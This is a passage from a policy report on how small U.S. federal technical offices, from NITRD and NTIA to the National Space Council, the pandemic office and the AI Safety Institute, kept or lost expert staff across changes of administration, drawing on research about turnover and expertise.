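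Neither office funds research. The agencies fund it from their own budgets and split the cost of the coordination office roughly in proportion to how much research each one funds.

Most of the coordination happens in working groups, where agency officials compare plans on subjects such as supercomputing, wireless spectrum and privacy. According to NITRD's website, the coordination office supplies technical expertise, plans and hosts the meetings, and does the administrative work. The office's director in November 2024, Craig Schlenoff, also co-chaired the committee above the working groups with a National Science Foundation official, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office said in 2020 that its director and deputy director were on loan from agencies.

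The other main product is a joint budget report to Congress. Agencies sort their computing research into 12 subject areas and report three years of spending, and NITRD publishes the totals. Without the report, anyone who wanted to know what the government spends on AI research would have to search the budgets of a dozen departments and agencies.

Both programs were still running in 2026. The president requested $7.8 billion for NITRD for fiscal year 2026, including $2.8 billion for AI. He requested $1.45 billion for nanotechnology, which involves 20 federal bodies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Biden had requested over $2.2 billion the year before, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*, so the nanotechnology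 request fell by about a third. Congress decides what agencies receive, but the drop shows that a coordination office can survive while a president tries to shrink the research it coordinates.

NITRD's latest report also looks thinner. The 2024 edition had a long chapter on each working group's activities and named the coordination office's leaders. The May 2026 edition has no such chapter and does not list the coordination office among its officials. It came out seven months into the fiscal year it covered, whereas the previous one came out in the second month. These differences may only reflect a change of format and a late budget, but they would also be consistent with a smaller staff at the coordination office.

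The coordination offices have almost no power to compel agencies. The nanotechnology office provides "technical and administrative support", and neither it nor NITRD's office can reject an agency's plan or move its money. In 2025 the National Academies reviewed the nanotechnology initiative and recommended, among other things, that the office take a census of the laboratories and instruments open to researchers. As of April 2026, the initiative was still considering the recommendations.

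This weakness probably helps explain why the offices have lasted. No cabinet secretary loses an argument because of them, and they readily fit their work to each president's interests. The 2026 nanotechnology report, for example, presents nanotechnology as a foundation for AI, energy dominance and space dominance, all Trump priorities. But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the Space Council and the White House pandemic office also could not give departments orders, and both emptied out. Agencies paid for the research offices and supplied many of their staff, so a new president had few White House jobs to leave vacant.

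### Telecommunications moves to the Commerce Department

Nixon created the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy (OTP) through a reorganization plan that took effect in April 1970. In a message to Congress, Nixon (1970) argued that the government needed the office to respond to "the rapid pace of change in communications". According to the Richard Nixon Foundation, one aim was to remove burdensome regulations and open the industry to competition.

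Unlike most White House offices, OTP also had the power to assign radio frequencies to the government's own stations. The Communications Act of 1934 gives this power to the president, and the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1970* (1970) transferred it to OTP's director. The military, air traffic controllers and weather forecasters all use radio, so somebody has to assign frequencies whoever is president.

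OTP relied on the Commerce Department's Office of Telecommunications for much of it. Staff there handled frequency assignments and did technical research, according to *A Short History of NTIA* (1999). They also served as the secretariat of a committee through which agencies had coordinated their use of radio since 1922.

Carter wanted to cut the staff of the Executive Office of the President by about 15 percent, and eliminating OTP provided part of the cut, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *March 1978*. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1977* (1977) set a deadline of April 1, 1978 for eliminating the office. In March 1978, OTP's responsibilities went to the Commerce Department, where the secretary combined them with the department's existing office to form the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

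In 1978 the telecommunications function moved permanently to Commerce, where many of its technical staff already worked, so they did not have to decide whether to follow it. When Nixon sent the science office's work to the National Science Foundation in 1973, most of the staff had refused to go. The telecommunications function also kept its authority over federal frequencies, which gave other agencies a reason to deal with NTIA even when the president was not interested in it.

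The role lost its place in the White House. In its *Activities and Programs, 1975-1976*, the Office of Telecommunications Policy had described itself as the president's principal adviser on telecommunications policy. The U.S. Government Manual gives NTIA almost the same title, but NTIA reports to the commerce secretary. An NTIA official who disagrees with the Pentagon about spectrum must first persuade the secretary, who has many other concerns, that the dispute is worth having. It is hard to measure how much influence the role lost in practice.

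NTIA also shows that an office can last for some time without its own statute. It operated under Carter's executive order for 14 years, until Congress passed the NTIA Organization Act in 1992. NTIA's website incorrectly gives this period as nearly 25 years. In May 2026 NTIA was still among the agencies that reported AI research to NITRD.

### A Space Council with a statute and no staff

The National Space Council is a committee of cabinet members and other senior officials that coordinates civil, commercial and military space policy. In 1961 its predecessor prepared a memorandum urging a moon landing as a national goal, but after that presidents mostly took advice from others. It had no dedicated staff left by 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016). Nixon closed it in 1973.

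Congress wanted a new space council after the Challenger disaster of 1986 because it thought the Reagan White House had been slow and secretive in deciding how to respond. Reagan vetoed the first bill, which prescribed in detail how the council should work. Two years later Congress passed a version that left matters such as membership to the president, as SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy* explains, and Reagan signed it late in 1988. The statute, which OpenJurist's *42 USC 2471* reproduces, made the vice president chair and said the council "may employ" up to seven staff. It did not require the president to use the council, and a bill that did might well have been vetoed too.

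George H. W. Bush used the council a good deal. The *National Space Council Authorization Act of 1990* authorized $1.2 million for it that year. Its small staff was the main force behind Bush's plan to return to the moon and go on to Mars, and in 1991 it persuaded the president and vice president to replace the head of NASA. Senior NASA officials strongly resented the staff's interventions. The council had less effect on military space programs.

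Clinton let the council lapse in January 1993 as part of a campaign pledge to shrink the White House staff, according to Sky & Telescope, but its statute stayed in force. During the 2008 campaign Obama promised to bring it back, and his science adviser told Congress in February 2009, "I have no doubt that it is going to happen." The administration then decided that existing offices could do the job. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and SpacePolicyOnline, except for the last row, which comes from ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Takes Lead in Coordinating National Space Policy After Council Revocation*.

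| Period | Who mainly coordinated space policy in the White House |
|---|---|
| 1976 to 1982 | Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) |
| 1982 to 1989 | A group under the National Security Council |
| 1989 to January 1993 | National Space Council, under Vice President Quayle |
| 1993 to June 2017 | OSTP and the National Security Council |
| June 2017 to January 2025 | National Space Council, under Pence and then Harris |
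| Since December 2025 | OSTP |

Because the statute had survived, Trump could revive the council in 2017 by executive order, without a new law. Biden kept it. The council met eight times under Pence and three times under Harris, according to The Washington Times (2025).

In the spring of 2025, press reports suggested that Trump would keep the council again. The main aerospace trade association wanted someone in the White House to be responsible for space. The newsletter Payload reported that SpaceX's top lobbyist had pushed to drop the council as a rival center of power. Months passed with no sign of activity, and Via Satellite (2025) noted that Trump had not named a chair, although the statute gives that role to the vice president. On December 18, the White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025) revoked Biden's order on the council and directed the science adviser to coordinate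 space policy.

An order cannot repeal a statute, so the council is better described as dormant for the second time, although several outlets reported that Trump had revoked it. It has been active for about 12 of the nearly 38 years since its statute took effect. The government kept coordinating space policy in the other years and issued national space policies in 1996, 2006 and 2010. The statute preserved the option of reopening the council, but no staff or working relationships could have lasted through 24 years of disuse.

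### The pandemic office loses its staff

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, after COVID-19. The Biden White House said the office's job was to advise the president, coordinate agencies before and during outbreaks, and help build expertise across the government. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office's staff peaked at 15 in 2024, but a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it had more than 20 employees. Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* puts the number at about 20.

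On either figure, well over half the staff had left by the time Trump took office in January 2025. The new administration inherited six people, and all of them had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, resigned in July. NOTUS describes Parker as the office's appointed head, but the office's former leader says Parker ran the National Security Council's biosecurity team and never took over the pandemic office. After Parker resigned, that team was empty too.

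The staff had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which went to the National Security Council as the office emptied. A playbook can record which agency does what, but it is less useful for knowing which official will answer the phone at night or why an earlier plan failed. One former official told NOTUS that the administration seemed to have taken the playbook out, but the official did not know how closely anyone was following it.

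The shortage of people may have delayed another biosecurity policy. In 2025 Trump restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave OSTP up to 180 days to issue new guidelines. They had not appeared by July 2026. A former official blamed turnover at OSTP and the National Security Council. The pandemic office was not formally responsible for the guidelines, but under Biden it had helped finish policies of this kind.

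By then the United States had experienced a record measles outbreak and other infectious disease scares, and a large Ebola outbreak was under way in Congo. In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a health official, in charge of the pandemic office. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as its director. She was on loan from the health department and was the only person NOTUS could identify on the staff. Former officials praised her experience, but one said the office could not work as "an army of one". American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, has requested records to learn which response plans are now in use.

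A White House spokesperson answered that three other councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. This can work, as a similar arrangement did for space policy between 1993 and 2017, but it depends on the councils having their own specialists. In the second half of 2025, the biosecurity team at one of them had none.

### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress created the National AI Initiative Office in the same defense bill that created the national cyber director's office. OSTP opened the AI office in January 2021, about a week before Trump's term ended (VentureBeat, 2021). According to the White House announcement, its job was to oversee and implement the national AI strategy and to be the "central hub" for coordinating AI research and policy across the government.

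The office came through its first change of administration well. Its founding director, Lynne Parker, stayed on under Biden and said in Senate testimony that she had served "across two administrations" (Parker (2023)). She was also deputy chief technology officer of the United States, so the office did not have her full attention. When she left in 2022, FedScoop reported that it was not clear who would replace her.

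In November 2024, the office had a director, Karen Kornbluh, and two staff members who represented it on the government's AI subcommittee. The subcommittee's executive secretary came from NITRD's coordination office, so even then that older, less prominent office was doing some of the routine work on AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the law still required OSTP to have the AI office, and listed it among ten federal groups with a role in overseeing AI. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors but sent written comments. GAO was describing legal duties, so its list is not evidence that anyone was working in the office.

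The joint budget report is a better clue. In 2024 its title included the AI office's name, and Kornbluh was listed near the front. The May 2026 edition fulfills the same reporting duty under the AI law, but its title omits the office and its opening pages name no director for it. The list of abbreviations includes the AI law but not the office.

The office's main task now belongs to OSTP as a whole. OSTP led the writing of the 2025 AI Action Plan and is responsible for overseeing it, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Some of the people doing this could still belong to the AI office on paper, since it was always part of OSTP. Other officials have taken a large part in AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the treasury secretary and the national cyber director disagreed over the administration's response to AI. The AI office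 still exists in law, but there is little sign that it still operates separately.

### Law, agency money and a low profile

Because the law kept these offices available, Trump could reopen the Space Council with an order, and the White House could restart the pandemic office with one appointment. The law also kept the annual AI report going, although NITRD had to produce it. But it did not keep people in their jobs, and Reagan's veto suggests why Congress finds this hard to change. Presidents resist legal limits on how they run the White House, so the bills that pass tend to leave staffing to them.

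Funding from agencies' budgets protected staff better, at least against neglect. Carter closed the telecommunications office and Clinton closed the Space Council partly to reduce White House staff. Closing NITRD's coordination office, which agencies fund, would do little to reduce that number. But agencies also funded 18F, through fees, and that did not protect it once Musk and GSA's new leaders wanted to close it.

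A low profile seems to protect an office from hostility, but much less from indifference. 18F was well known and had powerful critics, whereas a president is unlikely to campaign against the nanotechnology office. The AI office is the best example of the risk from indifference, since few people outside government would have noticed its staff leaving.

The two research offices had all three protections, so we can't tell from their survival which one mattered most. NTIA is more informative because it had no statute of its own until 1992. It had a department's budget and a daily task that other agencies depended on, and these seem to have been enough for it to survive. Bills to establish in law the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would therefore do more for its staff if they also secured its budget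 and gave it work that other agencies needed.

NTIA also comes closest to having kept technical competence. The research offices mainly bring together experts who work elsewhere, and those meetings could continue even if the offices lost much of their own knowledge. NTIA had to keep people who understood radio interference, because a badly chosen frequency can disrupt another agency's equipment, and that agency will complain.

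## What a change of administration does to expert staff

Experts in most of the other offices had weaker ties to the government than NTIA's specialists did, and a new administration could lose them without dismissing anyone.

| How an office loses people | What the new administration has to do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointees resign | Nothing, because they customarily leave by inauguration day | OSTP's directors |
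| Staff loans end | Nothing | OSTP's detailees |
| Term appointments expire | Nothing | Engineers at the old USDS |
| Posts stay vacant | Nothing | The National Space Council from 1993 to 2017 |
| Career experts resign, or stay but stop building their skills | Nothing formal, though its treatment of them matters | Nixon's science staff in 1973, most of whom refused to move |
| The president revokes an office's founding order | Sign another order | Biden's order on the Space Council |
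| Managers dismiss staff | Send notices | 18F in 2025 |

Five of these seven losses happen unless the new administration acts to prevent them. To keep its predecessor's experts, it has to renew loans, extend terms and fill posts within a few months, while its own managers are still arriving. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) reports that the government loses close to 3,000 top managers whenever a new president takes office. If an engineer's appointment expires in March, the official who would have signed the extension may have left in January.

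### How long agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that a well-known 1976 count, which found that only 27 of 421 government agencies had ended, left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. This omission was bound to make agencies look durable, and political scientists long believed that they almost never die.

Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them (59 percent) had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's own article gives 62 percent.

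Lewis then estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

The average risk in Lewis's data works out to only about 4 percent a year, so the 67 percent increase is less alarming than it sounds. If an agency has a 3 percent chance of ending each year under a friendly president and a 5 percent chance under an unfriendly one, its chance of surviving a four-year term falls from about 89 percent to about 81 percent.

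The estimates cover organizations, not the people in them. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Under this rule, two science agencies at the Interior Department that ended after the 1994 elections count the same, although the outcomes for expertise were nearly opposite. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, while the National Biological Service lost its independence but most of its staff moved, with their work, to the U.S. Geological Survey.

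### Who leaves after an election

Bolton and colleagues used the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The records exclude the Defense Department and people in sensitive jobs. The researchers compared the first year of each presidency with other years, allowing for differences in age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

Researchers found the clearest effect among career members of the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 top managers who work just below the political appointees. About 7.7 percent of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. Departures were also higher in agencies whose missions clashed with the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican. The predicted share of these managers leaving over three years was about 20 percent under the most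 favorable conditions and about 26 percent with a new president, a clashing mission and little presidential interest in the agency's work.

By contrast, employees in the top three grades of the ordinary pay scale became slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some were waiting for the jobs of departing executives.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found partisan cycles in turnover among political appointees but none in the civil service. The apparent conflict with the 110 extra departures may be mostly a matter of scale, since so few would be hard to see among some two million employees. Either way, ordinary transitions before 2020 did not cause mass departures from the career service.

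The losses of 2025 and 2026 were much larger in some places, such as CISA and the CHIPS office. The CHIPS losses came from dismissals and resignation offers, whereas the older studies mostly concern people choosing whether to stay. In *Expertise replaced*, a piece for the Partnership for Public Service, Piper looked at environmental, health and science agencies and concluded that fewer of their leaders now have the right expertise and more have "the right politics". The Partnership promotes a professional civil service, so it is not neutral, but Piper's description fits what happened at several of the offices above.

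Most career staff do not seem to leave just because they disagree with a president's policies. In 2018 a State Department employee told interviewers that carrying out the president's foreign policy was the job, whatever moral questions it raised. Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* reports that many others found it harder to accept that personal loyalty to the president seemed to matter more than their agency's mission during Trump's first term.

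### Why an official might stop learning

An expert who stays can also become less useful. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of why officials acquire expertise. It starts from the observation that much of what a good official knows is worth little to any other employer. Someone might spend two years mastering an agency's records and the details of one policy. Most of that effort is wasted if the official then loses the job or has no say in decisions, so officials who expect either outcome will not make the effort.

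The model has two periods. In the first, the legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, who then decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. The official makes a policy choice and then decides whether to stay. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with some probability, which represents job security. In the second period, the legislature gives more freedom to an official who has become an expert, because it expects better-informed decisions.

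Gailmard and Patty divide the officials in their model into zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who care only about pay. Jobs outside government pay more, so slackers leave after the first period without developing expertise. Zealots will accept lower pay and develop expertise if they expect enough influence later.

Suppose that an official values future influence at 10 and that the effort of becoming an expert subtracts 4. If p is the probability of keeping both the job and the influence, the expected gain is 10p − 4, so learning is worthwhile only when p is above 0.4. An official who puts p at 0.7 expects to gain 3. If a new administration lowers that estimate to 0.3, the same official expects to lose 1 and has no reason to start learning.

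Staying also means giving up a better salary elsewhere. If that sacrifice is worth 2, the net benefit of staying falls to 8 and p must exceed 0.5. If it is worth 5, p must exceed 0.8. Officials with lucrative alternatives therefore need much more assurance than others before they invest in knowledge that only the government can use.

Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that skills other employers value work differently. A software engineer has good reason to learn a new programming method even in an insecure job, because the next employer will pay for it. The engineer has much less reason to learn why the agency abandoned an earlier system, or which official in another department can be relied on for an answer. An insecure office might therefore have staff with excellent general skills but almost no institutional memory.

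In the model, the legislature can have either officials who carry out simple instructions and soon leave, or experts who stay because they want to influence policy. It cannot have experts who are neutral about policy, because such people would have no reason to become experts. This is probably too strong, since some people learn a subject because they enjoy it or want the respect of colleagues. But they too may lose interest if nobody uses their work.

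Survey evidence is broadly consistent with the model. Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, defines politicization as the concentration of policy influence among political appointees, and finds that it reduces expertise by increasing turnover and discouraging people from investing in knowledge. In a 2019 article, Richardson used an original survey of federal executives to show that those who disagreed with their appointees on policy were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Executives who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Existing unhappiness might explain all of these patterns, so the survey is better evidence that they are connected than that one causes another.

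Professional standards give some protection against staff departures, but apparently less in agencies with more political appointees, where it is most needed. Soni, Mistur and Emidy, in *The interactive effects of professionalism and politicization*, found that federal employees in more professional agencies were less inclined to leave, but that this effect was weaker where appointees made up a larger share of staff.

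Turnover figures do not capture the expertise lost when officials stop learning but stay in their posts. The loss may go unnoticed for years, until someone asks a question that the office could once have answered.

### What turnover does to the work

During George W. Bush's presidency, OMB graded federal programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the grade. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) used the grades of 614 programs to compare bureaus run by political appointees with bureaus run by career managers. After allowing for differences such as the type and size of the program, Lewis found that programs under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower. For a weak program, that is roughly the difference between the 5th and the 10th percentile.

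The appointees had somewhat more education and far more private management experience than career chiefs, but neither was associated with higher scores. Experience in the same bureau was associated with scores about 4 to 6 points higher, and each additional ten months in the job with scores 2 to 2.5 points higher. Both associations were smaller and less certain when Lewis also controlled for differences between departments. Career chiefs had held their posts for 38 months on average, compared with 17 to 20 months for appointees.

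The grades are an imperfect measure because the White House's budget office awarded them. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which suggests that politics affected some grades. Lewis argues that if graders were biased by who ran a program, they probably favored the president's own appointees, so the true gap would be larger.

A follow-up by Nick Gallo and Lewis covered 1,016 programs and distinguished between kinds of appointees. The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013) reports that programs run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career executives. The kind of appointees a president chooses therefore seems to matter, as well as the number.

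*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) comes closer to an experiment by comparing Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost with others where it narrowly won. When the party changed, new people took over many municipal jobs, including some in schools. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, while nearby schools that the municipality did not run showed no such effect. Brazilian mayors can replace many more ordinary employees than an American president usually can, so the study is better evidence of what civil service protection prevents than of what a typical U.S. transition does.

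The United States once had a system more like Brazil's. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* describes research on the Post Office, which performed better after the civil service system began because fewer people lost their jobs, especially in election years.

### Forty experts over four years

A hypothetical office that begins a presidential term with 40 experts and loses 15 percent of those remaining each year would have about 21 of them left after four years (40 × 0.85⁴). If it lost 40 percent each year, it would have about 5 left.

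A yearly departure rate of 15 percent is high by federal standards. In the records that Bolton and colleagues used, about 6 percent of all employees left in an average year, and about 4 percent in the top three ordinary grades. At 4 percent, the office would still have 33 of its 40 experts. But 15 percent is low for an office with a four-year limit on appointments, where the yearly rate is at least 25 percent.

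Now suppose a new president takes office and half of the 21 leave, so about 10 of the original 40 remain. Even if the office has hired steadily and still has 40 experts, three-quarters of them arrived after the four years began. Only those 10 are likely to remember why the office dropped a test method five years ago.

An ordinary transition would not cause half the expert staff to leave. Even if the experts reacted to a new president as strongly as senior executives do, the extra departures in the first year would come to less than one person. A loss of half the staff would require something else, such as a group of appointments that expire together or an administration that wants the experts gone.

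In this example, keeping experts through the transition helps more than reducing yearly departures. If the office cut its yearly losses from 15 to 10 percent, about 26 experts would reach the transition and 13 would remain after it. If it kept the 15 percent yearly rate but lost only a quarter of its experts at the transition, about 16 would remain. Staggering the end dates of term appointments would cost very little and could prevent some of the loss.

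### The case for turnover

The democratic argument for turnover is that voters choose a president, who can only carry out their wishes through officials. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* argues that "intransigent career employees" can frustrate that choice. It notes that political appointees hold fewer than 3,800 of about 2.2 million civilian jobs. The Heritage Foundation has also argued that appointees do necessary work that most career executives would not enjoy.

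In Lewis's study, bureau chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on program purpose and design, but not on planning, management or results. They seem to have been better at turning what elected leaders wanted into a clear program.

Political disagreement may also hurt an official's work. Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically* reports that Spenkuch and colleagues found larger cost overruns on federal contracts from 2004 to 2019 when the official in charge was politically at odds with the administration. But a government that replaced such officials at every change of party would lose their experience each time, even though many of them will agree with the next president.

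Gailmard and Patty's model also partly supports the critics. Experts in the model use their freedom to pull policy toward their own preferences. If a question is simple, or the experts want something very different from what elected leaders want, the legislature does better with officials who know less and follow instructions. This argument is harder to make about a complicated technology, because expert judgment is worth more when the effects of a policy are less certain.

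Turnover can also remove people who do poor work or defend outdated methods. It would do this best if managers chose whom to keep, but they don't choose in most of the losses in the table at the start of this section. A staff loan ends on a set date, however well the person has worked. When people leave by choice, those with the best offers elsewhere may well go first.

An agency can combine responsive leadership with a protected staff. Lewis cites research that found state revenue forecasts were most accurate when an appointed director led career employees, or a career director led employees who could be dismissed at will. Forecasting is a useful comparison because it is technical work whose errors eventually become obvious. A president who wants more control over a technical office could therefore choose its director and leave its specialists in place.

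### Small technical offices

Lewis's estimates of agency survival do not apply directly to most of the offices in this comparison, because the data exclude advisory bodies such as PSAC and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. A statute probably makes closure less likely for a small office too, though perhaps not by half.

The management findings came from bureaus that often had thousands of employees, and Lewis advises caution in applying them to small programs. Still, experience in the same bureau may matter more in a small office. A new chief of a large bureau can learn from dozens of experienced deputies, whereas the chief of a small office might have two.

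The reassuring figures on career staff are the least likely to carry over to a small office. Mid-level employees may wait for promotion in a department with hundreds of senior jobs, but an office of 40 people has few such jobs. Bolton and colleagues also counted people as leaving only when they disappeared from federal records, so a detailee who returned to another department covered by their data would not count as having left, even though the office had lost that person.

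Averages are also less useful when only one or two people have the relevant knowledge. In an office that loses 15 percent of its staff each year, the only employee who knows how to run a particular test has about a 48 percent chance of leaving within four years. If a second employee learns the test and the two decide independently whether to leave, the chance of losing both falls to about 23 percent. The chance is higher if both are on loans that end in the same month, because their departures are then linked.

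## The federal AI build-up of 2023 to 2025

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested frontier models for the Commerce Department, was a small technical office of this kind. It was part of a much larger surge that Biden ordered in October 2023, and it was little more than a year old when Trump took office in January 2025.

### From ChatGPT to Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI soon went from being the concern of a few specialists to a concern of the whole government. As with Sputnik, some specialists were already at work. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI, recalled in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that before ChatGPT the White House had published a nonbinding "AI Bill of Rights" and restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Leading AI companies later made voluntary commitments to the White House, and on October 30, 2023, Biden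 signed an executive order that turned some of the earlier ideas into instructions.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Its strongest demand on AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The reports covered training plans, protection against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior. By October 2024 companies were sending Commerce this information, according to the White House (2024), and the department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

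Most of the order consisted of tasks for agencies, with deadlines counted in days.

| Days allowed | Task |
|---|---|
| 45 | The White House convenes a task force on hiring AI specialists |
| 60 | OMB convenes a council of agencies on the government's own use of AI |
| 90 | Commerce begins requiring reports from AI developers |
| 150 | OMB tells agencies how to manage AI and to appoint chief AI officers |
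| 270 | Commerce publishes guidelines for testing AI models, and the Energy Department plans its own testing tools |

OMB issued its guidance on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. By that October, the White House reported that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks, all on schedule. Many of those tasks were reports, guidelines or new committees. An agency can publish guidelines on time without anyone following them, so the count of finished tasks was a weaker measure than the Year 2000 counts of repaired systems.

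To keep the work moving, the order created a White House AI Council of 28 named officials, chaired by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. A council that large could easily have failed as Roosevelt's large councils did, but Reed could form smaller groups within it, and Buchanan said agencies moved much faster when the chief of staff's office cared about something.

OMB chaired a separate council that handled the government's own use of AI. Each agency's chief AI officer sat on the council and had to promote AI within the agency while managing its risks. Because OMB chaired it, the council was connected to budget review from the start, whereas the national cyber director had to arrange such a connection.

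### Who the hiring drive hired

The order also began a "National AI Talent Surge". The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) counted at least 172 hires in the first five months. Agencies hired more than 150 of these directly, and most of the rest were innovation fellows. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* reported that the total had passed 200 by July. It passed 250 by October. If these counts are comparable, hiring slowed after the spring. Agencies had planned to add more than 500 people by September 2025 and said they needed another 350.

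OPM gave agencies two exceptions to the normal hiring rules. One was direct-hire authority for six kinds of job, including computer scientist and data scientist. About 30 percent of the AI job announcements used it. The other exception let agencies make excepted-service appointments of up to four years to carry out the order. The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire to build an "AI Corps", which had more than 30 of its planned 50 members by October 2024.

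The figure of 250 overstates what the government gained in technical competence. It covers "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which could include product managers, lawyers and recruiters. Agencies also reported their own numbers. Many of the recruits worked on using AI rather than overseeing it. Bennett (2025) reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that they helped shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and let veterans track their medical care. This work was useful, but someone who can build a better system for processing benefit claims does not necessarily know how to test whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon.

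### A testing office inside the standards agency

That kind of testing was AISI's job. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in Britain in November 2023, and Commerce put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The executive order assigned testing work to NIST but did not create AISI, which was legally a departmental unit that a commerce secretary could rename or close.

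AISI's first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a weak source because it is a wiki with machine-written summaries. If the figure is right, AISI started with less than half of what Congress gave the national cyber director's office for its first full year.

In February 2024 Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly as director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* later announced five more leaders. The best known was Paul Christiano, who would design and run tests of frontier models. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend, and later started a project to test companies' models from outside. Rob Reich, who dealt with civil society groups, was on leave from Stanford. Mark Latonero,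 the head of international work, had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, which lost an experienced official when he moved to AISI.

Recruiting people like Christiano also helped AISI get access to models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding that let the institute examine major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies were free to refuse, but Buchanan said that AISI's expertise had impressed them, and mentioned Christiano by name. Some companies also knew little about how AI and biology intersect, and the government could bring in specialists on the subject from the Energy and Defense departments.

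The first test came about a year after the order, when AISI and UK AISI examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024 (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). The two institutes called this joint testing, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that they had run "separate but complementary tests". They did not publish the results until November, four weeks after the model came out. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5 (*NIST's Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

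AISI could not employ specialists in every danger it needed to test for, and it borrowed many of them through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group, which AISI chaired, on November 20, 2024. The first members came from the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to contribute experts and equipment, develop test methods together, and run joint red-team exercises on nuclear, chemical, cyber and other risks. PSAC had similarly borrowed physicists for its missile panels, though TRAINS drew on people who already worked for the government or its laboratories.

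By then AISI also had a national security memorandum, issued in October 2024, that made it the government's center for testing advanced models. The White House called this a formal charter, but no statute established AISI.

### The handover

In December 2024 Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not" between the two administrations on AI. Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order, and he did so on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. A second order that month directed White House officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The review would have covered the memorandum that served as AISI's charter, because it came out of Biden's order.

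AISI's director left in early February. Vice President Vance then told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. AISI's staff did not attend, and shortly afterward the British government announced that it would drop "safety" from its own institute's name.

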